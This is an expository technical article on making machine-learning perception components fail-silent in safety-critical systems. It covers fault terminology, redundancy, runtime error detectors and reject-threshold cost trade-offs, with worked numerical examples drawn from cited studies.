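# Fail-silent behaviour for machine-learning components in safety-critical systems: enforcement, recovery and the cost of false alarms

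## What fail-silent means, and why a trained model is not fail-silent

A fail-silent component delivers either a correct output or no output. The idea comes from fault-tolerant computing, where engineers since the 1980s have built computers that stop before a wrong result can reach other parts of the system. This makes the rest of the system easier to design, because missing data is easier to notice and plan for than false data. The same guarantee would be useful for the machine-learning models that now interpret images in cars, drones and surgical robots. A trained model does not provide it, because it computes an answer for every input, including inputs for which it has no good answer. Engineers who want a model to be fail-silent must add mechanisms around it that block wrong outputs, and these mechanisms also raise false alarms, in which they discard correct outputs.

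In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) used a driving simulator to run a neural network that detects pedestrians in each frame from a car's forward-facing camera. In one run, the car turned a corner into low sun, and glare flooded the camera for about 1.5 seconds. A pedestrian was in clear view before and after the turn, but the network missed the person for 12 frames in a row during the glare. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 21 metres in 1.5 seconds. No program crashed and no error message appeared. The rest of the car kept receiving well-formed lists of objects, with the pedestrian missing from them.

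With the camera saturated, the detector probably could not have produced a correct list. It should instead have signalled unmistakably that no list was available. An empty list would not have worked, because the software that plans the car's path treats an empty list as an empty road.

The glare run was one of 100 that Yang and Wang deliberately made difficult, with rain, fog, low sun and street furniture in the way. They required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. It fell short in 31 of the 100 runs and gave no internal sign of trouble in any of those 31. In 100 ordinary runs it was 99% reliable. The 31 failures are weak evidence of how often this happens on real roads, but they show that the network's performance can collapse without warning.

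### Fault, error, failure

The standard definitions of failure, error and fault come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error, and it can lie dormant until some input activates it.

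In the glare case, the weakness that training left in the network is a dormant fault, and the saturated frame activates it. The wrong object list in the computer's memory is the error. The detector fails when it sends that list to the path planner. The car has not yet failed, because the list is still an internal error for the car as a whole, and a radar or an alert driver may compensate for it. All the safeguards that engineers put around a model act after the model fails and before the whole system does.

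Failures also differ in form. The detector in the glare delivered wrong content, but it could instead have delivered its list too late or not at all. Failure to deliver an output that was due is called an omission, and a fail-silent component fails only by omission.

The term "silent failure" has two conflicting meanings. Avižienis and colleagues use it for a system that delivers nothing, and they call a failure without a warning "unsignaled". In more recent writing on machine learning, it usually means a wrong output delivered with no sign that it is wrong, which is the opposite of fail-silent behaviour. Yang and Wang, for example, use it for a confident wrong output with no crash, exception or error code. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review on autonomous systems, likewise contrasts silent failures with visible ones such as a crashed program or a disconnected sensor.

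### The relatives of fail-silent

Fail-silent behaviour is closely related to fail-stop behaviour. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, described a processor that halts in response to any internal failure before the effects become visible. Schneider (1984), in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, divided this into three properties: the processor halts instead of making an erroneous change that others could see, other processors can detect that it has halted, and part of its storage survives so that another processor can read it and continue the work. Brasileiro (1995), in *Constructing Fail-Controlled Nodes for Distributed Systems*, notes that a fail-silent computer needs only the first property. Other computers may therefore have no direct indication that it has halted and have to work this out themselves.

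Other terms describe what a larger system does after a fault, but writers use them loosely. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) lists many publications on automated driving that use the terms without defining them. Its own scheme classifies a system's behaviour by whether a fault is present, whether the system can keep a safe state (one without unreasonable risk), whether it still delivers its function, and whether it performs as well as a fault-free system should.

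| Term | Safe state | Function after the fault | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | kept | continues | at least the normal level |
| Fail-degraded | kept | continues | below the normal level |
| Fail-safe | kept | stops, and the system moves to a defined condition | none |
| Fail-unsafe | lost | may continue or stop | any |

In this scheme, a label such as "fail-safe" applies to a particular combination of faults. One combination that the designers did not cover invalidates a label for the whole system, so calling a car "fail-safe" means little without a list of faults.

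The label also depends on where one draws the system boundary. Stolte and colleagues give the example of electronic steering with two motors on one steering rack. Motor A develops a fault and stops applying torque. Motor A by itself is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if motor B can supply all the torque the car needs, and fail-degraded if motor B supplies less than that but enough to drive safely.

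Earlier authors contradict one another on nearly all of these terms. Stolte and colleagues found that one group uses "fail-operational" for a system that keeps its functions going only until it reaches a defined state and then gives up normal operation, while another uses it for a system that carries on as if nothing had happened. Kopetz, writing on real-time computers, requires only a minimal level of service from a fail-operational system, which Stolte and colleagues would class as fail-degraded. Möller and Hansson use "fail-safe" for a system designed not to fail. Mauritz uses it for a component cut off from the rest of the system, which is what most people mean by "fail-silent". Carré explains "fail-silent" in one place as continued operation in a degraded mode and ten pages later as discontinued operation.

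Stolte and colleagues drop "fail-silent" from their scheme, partly because the literature does not separate it cleanly from "fail-safe". They also find it hard to imagine a system with no output at all, since sudden silence from something that is normally active also conveys information. They are right about that, but it is a weak reason to give up the term for a component inside a larger system. The next component needs the information that silence conveys, and the empty object list did not supply it.

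Much of the confusion clears up if "fail-silent" describes a component and "fail-safe" a whole system. Usage follows this distinction only partly. Stolte and colleagues report that systems described as fail-silent are usually parts of a larger system, but most definitions of "fail-safe" in their review apply to whatever system or subsystem is under study. Kopetz's remark that a safe state is a condition of the controlled object, not of the computer controlling it, supports the stricter usage. A stationary train is safe whatever its computers are doing. If an obstacle detector stops producing output at 50 km/h, it has behaved correctly as a fail-silent component, but the car is still moving without information about obstacles ahead and becomes safe only when something else reacts to the missing output.

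### How two processors make a silent computer

Ordinary processors are not fail-silent, so engineers build the property out of two of them. The hardware version appears in the patent *Efficient schemes for constructing reliable computing nodes in distributed systems*: a pair of processors runs in exact step from one clock, and a simple comparator blocks all output once the two data streams differ. Brasileiro, Ezhilchelvan and colleagues (1996), in *Implementing fail-silent nodes for distributed systems*, achieved the same in software, with two off-the-shelf processors and no special circuits. Brasileiro's thesis of the year before sets out the procedure:

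1. Both processors receive the same input messages in the same order. If the order differed, two healthy processors could produce different results, and the comparison would mistake this for a failure.
2. Each processor runs the same program, signs its result and sends it to the other.
3. Each compares the result it receives with its own. If they match, it adds a second signature and sends the message out. The rest of the system accepts only messages with both signatures.
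4. If the results differ, or if the other's result does not arrive in time, the processor stops comparing and signing. Without a second signature, no new valid message can leave the pair.

A faulty processor can still release a message late if it already holds one that its partner has signed. Brasileiro's design limits this to one late message, whose content is still correct.

The comparison does not identify which processor is right, and it does not need to. It also contains no description of the correct answer, which the healthy processor produces by running the program.

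This works because two processors that break down for unrelated reasons will hardly ever produce the same wrong result at the same moment. Fail-silence is therefore a matter of probability, even for conventional computers. Schneider acknowledges that with finite hardware, enough simultaneous failures can disable all the error detection, so any real fail-stop processor is an approximation. Avižienis and colleagues make the same reservation when they define a system as fail-silent if its failures are silent "to an acceptable extent".

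### Why comparison does not silence a model

If the pedestrian network runs on both processors, they hold the same weights and receive the same saturated frame, so they compute the same list, which omits the pedestrian. The comparator detects no difference and passes the output.

The duplication can still catch some hardware faults. If a stray particle flips a bit in one processor's memory, the two lists will probably differ and the pair will fall silent, as it would with any other program. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) states that two identical classifiers can confirm that the hardware carried out the calculation correctly, but that failures built into the design call for diverse classifiers. Duplication also misses bad sensor data. Brasileiro observes that copies of a program do not diverge when a faulty source feeds them all the same erroneous data,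 and his procedure ensures that they all get the same data.

A bug in an ordinary program also defeats the comparison, since both copies contain it. Conventional engineering guards against bugs separately, by having reviewers and testers check the program against a written specification before it goes into service. The duplicated processors then only have to deal with hardware faults.

For a trained model that first defence is missing. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists the lack of a well-defined specification first among the new problems that machine-learned perception brings. Its example of a case that does work is a factory robot that must not collide with a human. Engineers can compare the robot's braking distance with the distance that a laser measures to the nearest obstacle. A car that should stop for a pedestrian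 but only slow down for another vehicle has to distinguish the two, which it cannot do from the laser distance. The camera image may contain the answer, but engineers train a network to find it because nobody has managed to write down which arrangements of pixels count as a pedestrian. Sometimes the network has no correct answer available. If a dog runs across the road and the network's fixed set of categories does not include dogs, the only right output is silence.

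The taxonomy by Stolte and colleagues has the same limit. Its definitions of the fail- terms assume that the specification is sufficient and that the technology's limits are fully described. The definitions apply to things that break, which is the subject of the automotive standard ISO 26262, while ISO 21448 covers insufficient specifications and technical limitations. A network that misses a pedestrian in low sun has not broken, because it is doing what its training made it do.

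An obvious fix is to compare two different models. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) warns that identical copies could all fail in the same way and suggests varying the architecture, the training data or the starting weights. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...*, measured how much such variation helps. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and small photographs, then computed the correlation between the two networks' errors, where 0 means no linear link and 1 means that the two always fail together. When both networks were trained on the same data, the correlation was about 0.71 on letters and 0.74 on photographs. Training each network on a separate half of the data lowered it to about 0.58 and 0.65. Changing the architecture or the method of setting the starting weights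 made almost no difference.

Correlations of that size ruin the arithmetic of redundancy. If each network is wrong with a small probability *p*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then both are wrong together with a probability of roughly

*ρp* + *p*².

If two networks each err once in a thousand inputs and their errors are independent, they will err together once in a million. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, they will err together about six times in ten thousand, or 600 times as often. Comparing their outputs would still catch some of these cases when the task is reading letters, because two networks can misread a letter in different ways. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a pedestrian ahead, comparison would catch none of them, because two wrong answers are always the same.

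Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the test images into eight groups by how confident the two networks were. In the most confident group the correlation was 0.99 or 1.0, and in the least confident it was between 0.23 and 0.45. The figures near 1 are probably based on few errors, since confident answers are mostly right, and the researchers call their results preliminary. Still, the pattern is unwelcome because a second network is most likely to disagree with the first where the first was already unsure.

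Ferreira and colleagues say that a network's confidence score cannot be used as it stands to detect wrong answers, because networks give wrong answers with high scores. In simulated runs, Yang and Wang used a separate program to raise an alarm when the network's confidence dropped or when a tracked pedestrian vanished from its output. The program caught 29 of the 31 failures. In the other two, the network had labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence.

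### The parts that stand in for the missing property

Neither a copy of the model nor the model's own score will reliably silence it, so engineers build fail-silent behaviour from separate parts. In the glare case, the parts would act in this order.

An error detector examines the frame, the network's internal activity or its output, and scores how likely the output is to be wrong. A rejection threshold turns the score into a decision to accept or reject the output. Together they form the monitor, which misses an error if it accepts a wrong list and raises a false alarm if it rejects a correct one. If the monitor rejects the list, the gate withholds it, so the path planner receives an omission instead of a wrong list. The gate has to do this before the planner uses the list. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* places the critical moment at this point, when a false picture of the world becomes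 the basis for action, which is often well before the final command to the brakes. Once the gate has withheld the list, a fallback takes over, perhaps a radar, the driver or a controlled stop.

The last part is the return to service, which the classical design lacks. Once Brasileiro's pair of processors falls silent, it never resumes by itself, which is reasonable if silence means that a processor has broken. In the simulated run, the sun was gone after a second and a half, and the camera and the network worked as well as before. If a detector stayed silent permanently, the first low sun would put it out of service for good, so the system needs a rule for when to use its outputs again.

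## Detecting that an output is wrong

The correct answer is not available at run time, so an error detector has to rely on indirect signs that an output is probably wrong, and it makes mistakes of its own. Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues (2025), in *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors*, treat the detector as a second classifier, which takes an input and the model's answer and returns 1 for "wrong" or 0 for "correct". They trained one for a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network classified 97% of 1,000 test images correctly, and the detector flagged 2.6% of the images, close to the actual error rate. But the correlation between its flags and the actual errors was only 0.48, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance. These figures imply that the detector caught a little under half of the errors and that roughly half of its flags were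 false alarms.

Engineers cannot expect to build a perfect detector. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a pedestrian is ahead, it would amount to a perfect model, because reversing each answer it rejected would correct every error. Engineers therefore have to choose among imperfect signs of error, and different signs indicate different problems.

### Three things a detector can test for

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three tests that researchers often conflate. Their example is a network that finds the runway in camera images from a landing aircraft.

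A detector can test whether the system has left its operational design domain, meaning the conditions its designers built it for. For the runway network, these include a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, a roll angle of at most 10 degrees to either side, and clear daylight.

A detector can also test whether the input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. An image may be out-of-distribution even on a flight within the design domain, for instance if the training set contained no desert airfields.

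Finally, a detector can test whether a particular model will err on a given input. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) calls this "out-of-model-scope" detection, where a model's scope is the set of inputs on which it is correct. Two networks trained on the same images have different scopes, so an input may be safe for one and not for the other.

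Fail-silence depends on the model's scope, meaning the inputs it handles correctly. A component that rejects only unfamiliar inputs still delivers the model's wrong outputs on familiar ones. Checking the design domain and the input's familiarity remains useful, because engineers can do both before the network runs and without examples of its errors.

### Reading the conditions and the image

The detectors that need the least computation compare measured operating conditions with a written list. Dario and colleagues check the aircraft's position and attitude against six ranges, which takes a few comparisons per image and uses the kind of sensors that aircraft use for navigation. Engineers can verify and certify rules this simple. The check catches an approach at too steep a bank but misses fog, because the image set came with no weather data. The written ranges may also not match the training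 data. In this case, only 64% of the 12,212 training images lay within them.

Conditions are a poor guide to errors within the domain. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) ran a published object detector on street scenes and recorded the weather, type of road, time of day, brightness, contrast and blur for each image. They then trained several classifiers to predict from these conditions alone whether the detector had missed an object. A monitor that decided at random caught about half of the images with a missed object. A decision tree caught 47% and a simple statistical classifier 39%, and both wrongly rejected about a fifth of all images, nearly as many as the random monitor. Their own monitor, which uses rules that people can read, rejected very few correct outputs, but it raised few alarms of any kind and caught only about 4% of the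 errors. The weather labels also came from human annotators, so a car in service would need some way to measure the weather.

Other detectors use the image itself. Dario and colleagues compute its brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and number of edges. They fit a distribution to each property over the training images and flag any new image that falls in an extreme tail, such as the outermost 1%. These checks need little computation, and the saturated frame in the simulated glare run would very probably fail the brightness check.

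Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, report an independent test of similar checks on photographs of welds from a Renault factory. On 11,000 images, the brightness and blur checks caught 90% to 100% of the clearly degraded pictures. Of their alarms, 68% to 79% were justified, meaning that the picture was degraded, whether or not the weld classifier had got it wrong. The results therefore show that the checks recognise bad pictures, but not what share of wrong outputs they catch (their detection coverage).

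Simple statistics of brightness and edges miss a change of content such as a dog in good light, because the image's brightness and edges are still ordinary. Ferreira and colleagues consider autoencoders more likely to notice such changes. An autoencoder is a second network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and the detector flags the image if the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version is large. This requires running another network on every frame, and that network may not have learned the same features as the one it monitors.

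An image monitor can also learn where one particular model is weak. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, do this for a network that reads road signs:

1. They degrade clean pictures by set amounts. For haze of strength *ε* and colour *C*, each pixel *x* becomes (1 − *ε*)*x* + *εC*. They also blur the pictures, and combine haze and blur at every level.
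2. They measure the sign reader's accuracy on each degraded set.
3. They label each set by that accuracy: above 70% the car drives normally, between 40% and 70% it limits its speed, and below 40% it stops driving itself.
4. They train a second network to predict the label from the picture.

The resulting monitor predicts the sign reader's average accuracy in such conditions but does not assess whether it has read a particular sign correctly. With these thresholds, the car would carry on normally in a haze where the reader misreads one sign in four, so the monitor can support a decision to slow down but cannot make the sign reader fail-silent.

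### Reading the network

A network turns its input into a list of numbers, called features, before its last layer converts them into an answer. A detector can compare these features with those from training. The best-known measure is the Mahalanobis distance. Let *e*(*x*) be the features of input *x*, *μ* the average features of one class in the training data, and *S* the covariance matrix, which records how widely the features vary and how they vary together. The squared distance to that class is

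*d*(*x*) = (*e*(*x*) − *μ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*e*(*x*) − *μ*).

The detector computes the distance *d* from the input to each class and flags the input if even the nearest class is far away. A cruder version, the box monitor, stores the lowest and highest value of each feature and flags any input that falls outside those ranges. Guérin and colleagues found that building the box monitor without the training images that the network misclassified raised its average detection coverage from 75% to 77%, with no visible loss in the share of alarms that were justified.

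Feature distance catches an input that lands far from every known class, even if the last layer gives it a confident label, but misses an input whose distinguishing features the network never learned. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. Telling cats from trucks does not require the features that separate cats from dogs, so the dogs landed among the cats. A random dog image scored as more unusual than a random image from the trained classes with probability 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing.

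Better distance measures can fix only part of this problem. Li and colleagues trained a classifier directly on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector could do in advance, and even it could not separate them cleanly on hard sets. The error shrinks slowly as networks get larger, and it was still above 5% for the largest network they tried, which was pre-trained on internet-scale data. Keeping only the most informative features improved the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points, but the best features for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

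The distance for one layer takes little computation compared with running the network. Monitoring several layers takes more memory and time. Ferreira and colleagues report that the field has no settled guidance on which layer to choose.

The network's output probabilities cost nothing extra to obtain. A classifier usually ends with a softmax function, which converts its final scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If *p*(*c*|*x*) is the number for class *c*, the two standard measures are

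- maximum softmax probability: *s*(*x*) = max *p*(*c*|*x*), the largest of the numbers;
- entropy: *H*(*x*) = −Σ *p*(*c*|*x*) log *p*(*c*|*x*), summed over all classes.

The detector flags an input if the maximum class probability *s* is low or the entropy *H* is high. With three classes, an output of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has *s* = 0.98 and *H* = 0.11. An output of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 has *s* = 0.40 and *H* = 1.08, close to the highest possible entropy of 1.10.

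Both measures catch a blurred sign that could be a 30 or an 80, but they miss confident mistakes. Softmax only rescales scores, so a value of 0.98 need not mean that the network is right 98% of the time. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, and on average more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed. When a language model judged whether one sentence follows from another, over 90% of unfamiliar sentence pairs passed. The measures also raise false alarms on ordinary pictures. A photograph that contains two objects has two acceptable labels, so the network splits the probability between them and the picture looks about as suspicious as an unfamiliar one.

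A pedestrian detector has a further gap, because it gives probabilities only to the objects it lists and so gives none to a pedestrian it misses. Dario and colleagues note that most methods for detecting wrong outputs were made for networks that classify whole images, and that few exist for networks that locate objects.

### Comparing the answer with other evidence

Comparing successive frames can reveal that the network has missed a pedestrian. Real objects do not vanish and reappear from one frame to the next, so a consistency check flags an object that was in the recent frames and disappears without leaving the camera's view. Other checks look for labels that change or boxes that jump in size. The monitor for the pedestrian network in Yang and Wang's simulations relied partly on such disappearances. Consistency checks catch flicker and sudden loss but miss an error that is constant from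 the start, such as a pedestrian labelled as a statue in every frame.

The check needs little computation, but it takes time because it uses several frames. At ten frames a second, a car at 50 km/h travels about four metres while the monitor waits three frames to confirm a disappearance. The tolerable delay depends on the downstream components. In the stopped-car scenario that Salvi and colleagues use, the tracking software drops an object after nine missed detections in a row, and five more lead to a crash. Kaakai and Raffi propose combining checks on the present frame, the recent past and the near future. The near-future check extrapolates a trend to predict whether the output is about to leave its permitted range. They had results only for the present-frame checks.

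A disagreement among several models is another sign of error. Engineers train *M* networks, average their probabilities, and compute

disagreement = *H*(average output) − average of the *M* separate entropies.

If two networks each assign probability 1 to a different label, their average is an even split with an entropy of 0.69. Each network's own entropy is 0, so the disagreement is 0.69. If both networks instead report an even split, the disagreement is 0, because their outputs match in marking the picture as ambiguous. The measure therefore catches inputs for which the training data did not settle the answer. It misses errors that the networks share, and measurements by Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that networks with the same training data share many.

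More training data does not help. Li and colleagues trained a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks using a method that tracks all the plausible versions of the model. As they added training data, these versions converged, and the ability to spot unfamiliar inputs fell towards that of a single model. Running *M* networks also takes about *M* times the computation of running one. Monte Carlo dropout, a popular shortcut, saves memory by running one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, but it still needs many passes. Ferreira and colleagues judge that the approximations available for real-time use are either too slow or too unreliable for safety-critical systems.

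The most independent evidence comes from a second sensor. A lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and a monitor can project its points into the camera image and flag conflicts, such as points from a solid object where the network has labelled the road empty. Ferreira and colleagues also describe a monitor that runs the same object detector on two cameras and treats a mismatch as a possible missed object. These comparisons are good at catching geometric errors, such as a pedestrian missing from the network's list of objects. They cannot catch a wrong label on a correctly located object, because a pedestrian and a statue return much the same laser points. A second camera facing the same low sun may fail together with the first. Adding a second sensor also requires extra hardware and work to keep the two sensors aligned and synchronised.

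### Why unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Much of the research behind these detectors, especially those that read features and probabilities, aimed to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Guérin and colleagues argue that this is only a rough proxy for detecting wrong outputs. They give two examples from a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The network correctly labels a picture of a cat that has been brightened by a factor of four and looks nothing like the training data. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would discard this correct answer. It would also miss the network's error when it labels an unaltered picture of a frog as a ship, because that picture comes from the same collection as the training data.

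"Unfamiliar" is also hard to define, because no level of brightening separates familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. The network was right on 94% of the original pictures, 80% of those brightened by a factor of two, 55% at a factor of three and 38% at a factor of four.

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs by rejecting every image they knew to be unfamiliar and accepting the rest. They tested it in 54 cases, pairing each of three image collections with nine kinds of unfamiliar data and using two network designs. When the unfamiliar images showed objects from unknown classes, which the network cannot classify correctly, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in the typical case. It missed a larger share when the images were altered or maliciously manipulated, and in those cases it also rejected many correct answers.

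Those percentages overstate the detector's performance, because unfamiliar images made up a large part of each test. Suppose that a network is wrong on 6% of familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar one, and that one input in a hundred is unfamiliar. Out of 10,000 inputs, it makes 100 errors on unfamiliar inputs and 594 on familiar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch 100 of those 694 errors, or about 14%.

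Later work mostly supports the argument. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several recent studies in which methods tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs generally did not perform well at detecting a model's own errors. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) points out that researchers use the same scores for both tasks but evaluate the tasks separately, although a system in service receives a mix of unfamiliar inputs and familiar ones that it misclassifies.

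*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detection methods on 56 image models and concluded that the methods can distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones that the model misclassifies, so they do more than pick out misclassified images. This helps when the goal is to find unfamiliar inputs, but it is a drawback for a fail-silent component, because a detector that makes this distinction well rates the model's errors on familiar inputs as less suspicious.

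Training a model to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs can also reduce its accuracy on known objects. Li and colleagues trained a network to give evenly spread probabilities on a collection of odd pictures. It became better at flagging most kinds of unknown object, but its accuracy on altered pictures of known objects fell by more than ten percentage points. They also added an "anything else" class, trained on examples of cups and skyscrapers, to a network that distinguishes keyboards from porcupines. This worked for bottles and cans, which resemble the examples, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the network's original classes.

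Checks for unfamiliar inputs can still be useful. A detector that reads the network's features depends on a network that a corrupted image disturbs. In the runway tests by Dario and colleagues, the simple image statistics caught far more of the errors on corrupted images than the box monitor did. Whatever a detector reads, engineers should score it by the wrong outputs it catches and the correct ones it rejects. This is easy to do on labelled test data, where they can compare the model's outputs with the correct answers.

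### When the hardware corrupts the calculation

All these detectors rely on the computer carrying out the network's arithmetic correctly. A stray particle, a worn chip or an attacker can flip a bit in memory or during a multiplication, and the damage depends on which bit flips. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping the last bit changes it by less than a ten-millionth.

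A range check compares each value that a layer produces at run time with the smallest and largest values that engineers recorded for that layer on normal data. The check needs two comparisons per value and catches the enormous numbers that do the most harm, but it misses corrupted values that stay within the limits. Some designs clip an out-of-range value back into range and continue running, as in the 2021 work on range restriction that *RangeGuard* (2026) cites. Clipping may leave a wrong answer in place, so a fail-silent component also needs the check to raise an alarm.

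Checksums are more exact. Networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and if *C* = *AB*, the column sums of *C* must equal the column sums of *A* multiplied by *B*. Suppose *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), so its column sums are 62 and 72. The column sums of *A* are 4 and 6, and multiplying them by *B* also gives 62 and 72. If a flipped bit turns the 43 into 59, the first column adds up to 78 instead of 62, which reveals the fault. For two *n* × *n* matrices, the product takes about *n*³ multiplications and the check only about *n*², so the check takes a smaller share of the computation as the matrices grow. Huang and Abraham published the method in 1984, and *ESupNNet* (2026) lists several later versions for neural networks.

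*Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) applies a checksum to attention, the operation at the core of language models and many recent vision models. Its tests flipped a bit at a random moment in each of 10,000 runs. Some faults went undetected because they produced values that floating-point arithmetic cannot represent. A fault can also go undetected if an error in the product and an error in the checksum cancel out. A flip in the checksum circuit alone raises a false alarm. The design relies on a separate mechanism to protect stored data, since a weight corrupted before the multiplication enters both sides of the comparison and the sums still match.

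Stored weights therefore need their own protection. *SANAI* (2026) hides check bits inside the weights, so they need no extra memory. The researchers injected 70,192 single-bit faults into each of two designs. One design caught every flip of the second-highest bit and half of the flips in the next bit down. It missed most flips of the lowest bits, which barely change a weight and do not harm accuracy. More worryingly, it also missed flips in another bit, apparently the sign bit, where one alternative setting raised detection to only about 21%. Neither design raised a false alarm on 100 fault-free images.

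Engineers can also build the checks into the chip. *From Characterization to Microarchitecture* (2026) compares such checks with full duplication on a neural-network processor. Duplication added 20% to 132% overhead, while the built-in checks added 3.55% on average and caught more than 98% of the errors at every fault rate tested. Coverage that high is possible because the arithmetic has an exact result to check against, whereas a detector of wrong labels never has one.

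## The rejection threshold: turning wrong outputs into missing ones

The rejection threshold sets how suspicious an output may look before the gate withholds it. A stricter threshold catches more wrong outputs but also discards more correct ones. The settings range from passing every output, as the model would without a monitor, to withholding every output, which prevents all errors but makes the component useless. The best setting depends on how serious an error is compared with an omission, and on how well the monitor's scores separate wrong outputs from correct ones.

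### Four kinds of output

Researchers at the University of Florence track this trade-off in a two-by-two table. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) contains an early form of the table, and *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) applies it to many kinds of monitor. The 2025 paper defines a fail-controlled classifier as one with added parts that let it withhold outputs. The model is either correct or wrong on a given input, and its output is either delivered or withheld, so there are four possible results, whose shares add up to 1.

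In one of their experiments, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had to tell attacks from normal traffic in a public collection of network traffic records. Its monitor used a second ensemble of trees to look for suspicious inputs and a threshold to reject any answer to which the forest gave a probability below 0.8. To simulate unexpected inputs in service, the researchers left three kinds of attack out of the training data, and these made up 20% of the test data.

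| | Model correct | Model wrong | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 0.752 | 0.025 (missed errors) | 0.777 |
| Withheld | 0.125 (false alarms) | 0.098 | 0.223 |
| Sum | 0.877 | 0.123 | 1 |

Without a monitor, the forest gets 123 of every 1,000 outputs wrong. The monitor withholds 98 of these, a detection coverage of about 79%, and lets 25 through. It also withholds 125 correct outputs, so only 43.9% of its alarms are justified. The rest of the system now receives 777 outputs, and the number of correct ones falls from 877 to 752. Accuracy therefore rises from 87.7% to 96.8% as a share of delivered outputs, but falls to 75.2% as a share of all inputs. Reporting only one of these figures leaves out either the improvement in delivered outputs or the loss of correct ones.

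Some of the false alarms occur because the input check rejects unfamiliar inputs that the forest classifies correctly. The check rejected 83% of the unknown attacks, or about 166 of every 1,000 test records. The forest made 123 errors per 1,000 records, so it must have classified at least 43 of those 166 correctly.

### What an error has to cost

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on two costs. Let *E* be the cost of delivering a wrong output and *S* the cost of silence, and suppose that delivering a correct output costs nothing. If an output is wrong with probability *p*, delivering it costs *pE* on average, while withholding it costs *S*. Withholding is cheaper when *pE* > *S*, which means

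*p* > *S*/*E*.

This is Chow's rule, named after a 1970 paper by C. Chow. If an error is five times as bad as an omission, the monitor should deliver only outputs with a probability of at least 0.8 of being correct and reject the rest. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability makes no difference beyond the threshold, because the rule delivers an answer at 0.88 just as it does at 0.96. On a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer has a probability of at least 0.5, so rejecting it can be worthwhile only if an error is more than twice as bad as an omission.

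The same comparison works for a whole monitor. On the network data, the forest without a monitor costs 0.123*E* per output. With the monitor, the cost is 0.025*E* for the missed errors plus 0.223*S* for the omissions. The monitor pays for itself if

0.098*E* > 0.223*S*,

which means that an error has to cost more than about 2.3 times as much as an omission. This break-even ratio is simply 1 divided by the share of alarms that were justified (1/0.439), so it is easy to work out for any monitor.

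The ratio also has an upper limit. Withholding every output does harm *S* per output, which is less than the expected harm from running the monitored forest once an error is more than about 31 times as harmful as an omission, because 3.2% of the delivered outputs are still wrong. A missed pedestrian is probably thousands of times as harmful as a moment without data. At a ratio of 1,000, delivering outputs makes sense only if fewer than one in 1,000 of them is wrong, which would require a much better detector or a much stricter threshold than this experiment used.

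Even between these limits, a monitor that reduces overall harm may still reject too many outputs. Suppose an error is about 2.3 times as harmful as an omission. Chow's rule then rejects outputs whose probability of being wrong exceeds about 0.44. The outputs withheld in the experiment were wrong 43.9% of the time on average, so unless they were all equally doubtful, some had a probability of error below the threshold and should have been delivered.

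How much a missing output matters also depends on the situation. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) generalises the rule by letting the penalty for a rejection depend on the input. Khokhar and colleagues note that a system for reading traffic signs can reject an uncertain answer now and then, provided that it recognises the sign early enough for the car to react. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its other systems have to cope with the missing output.

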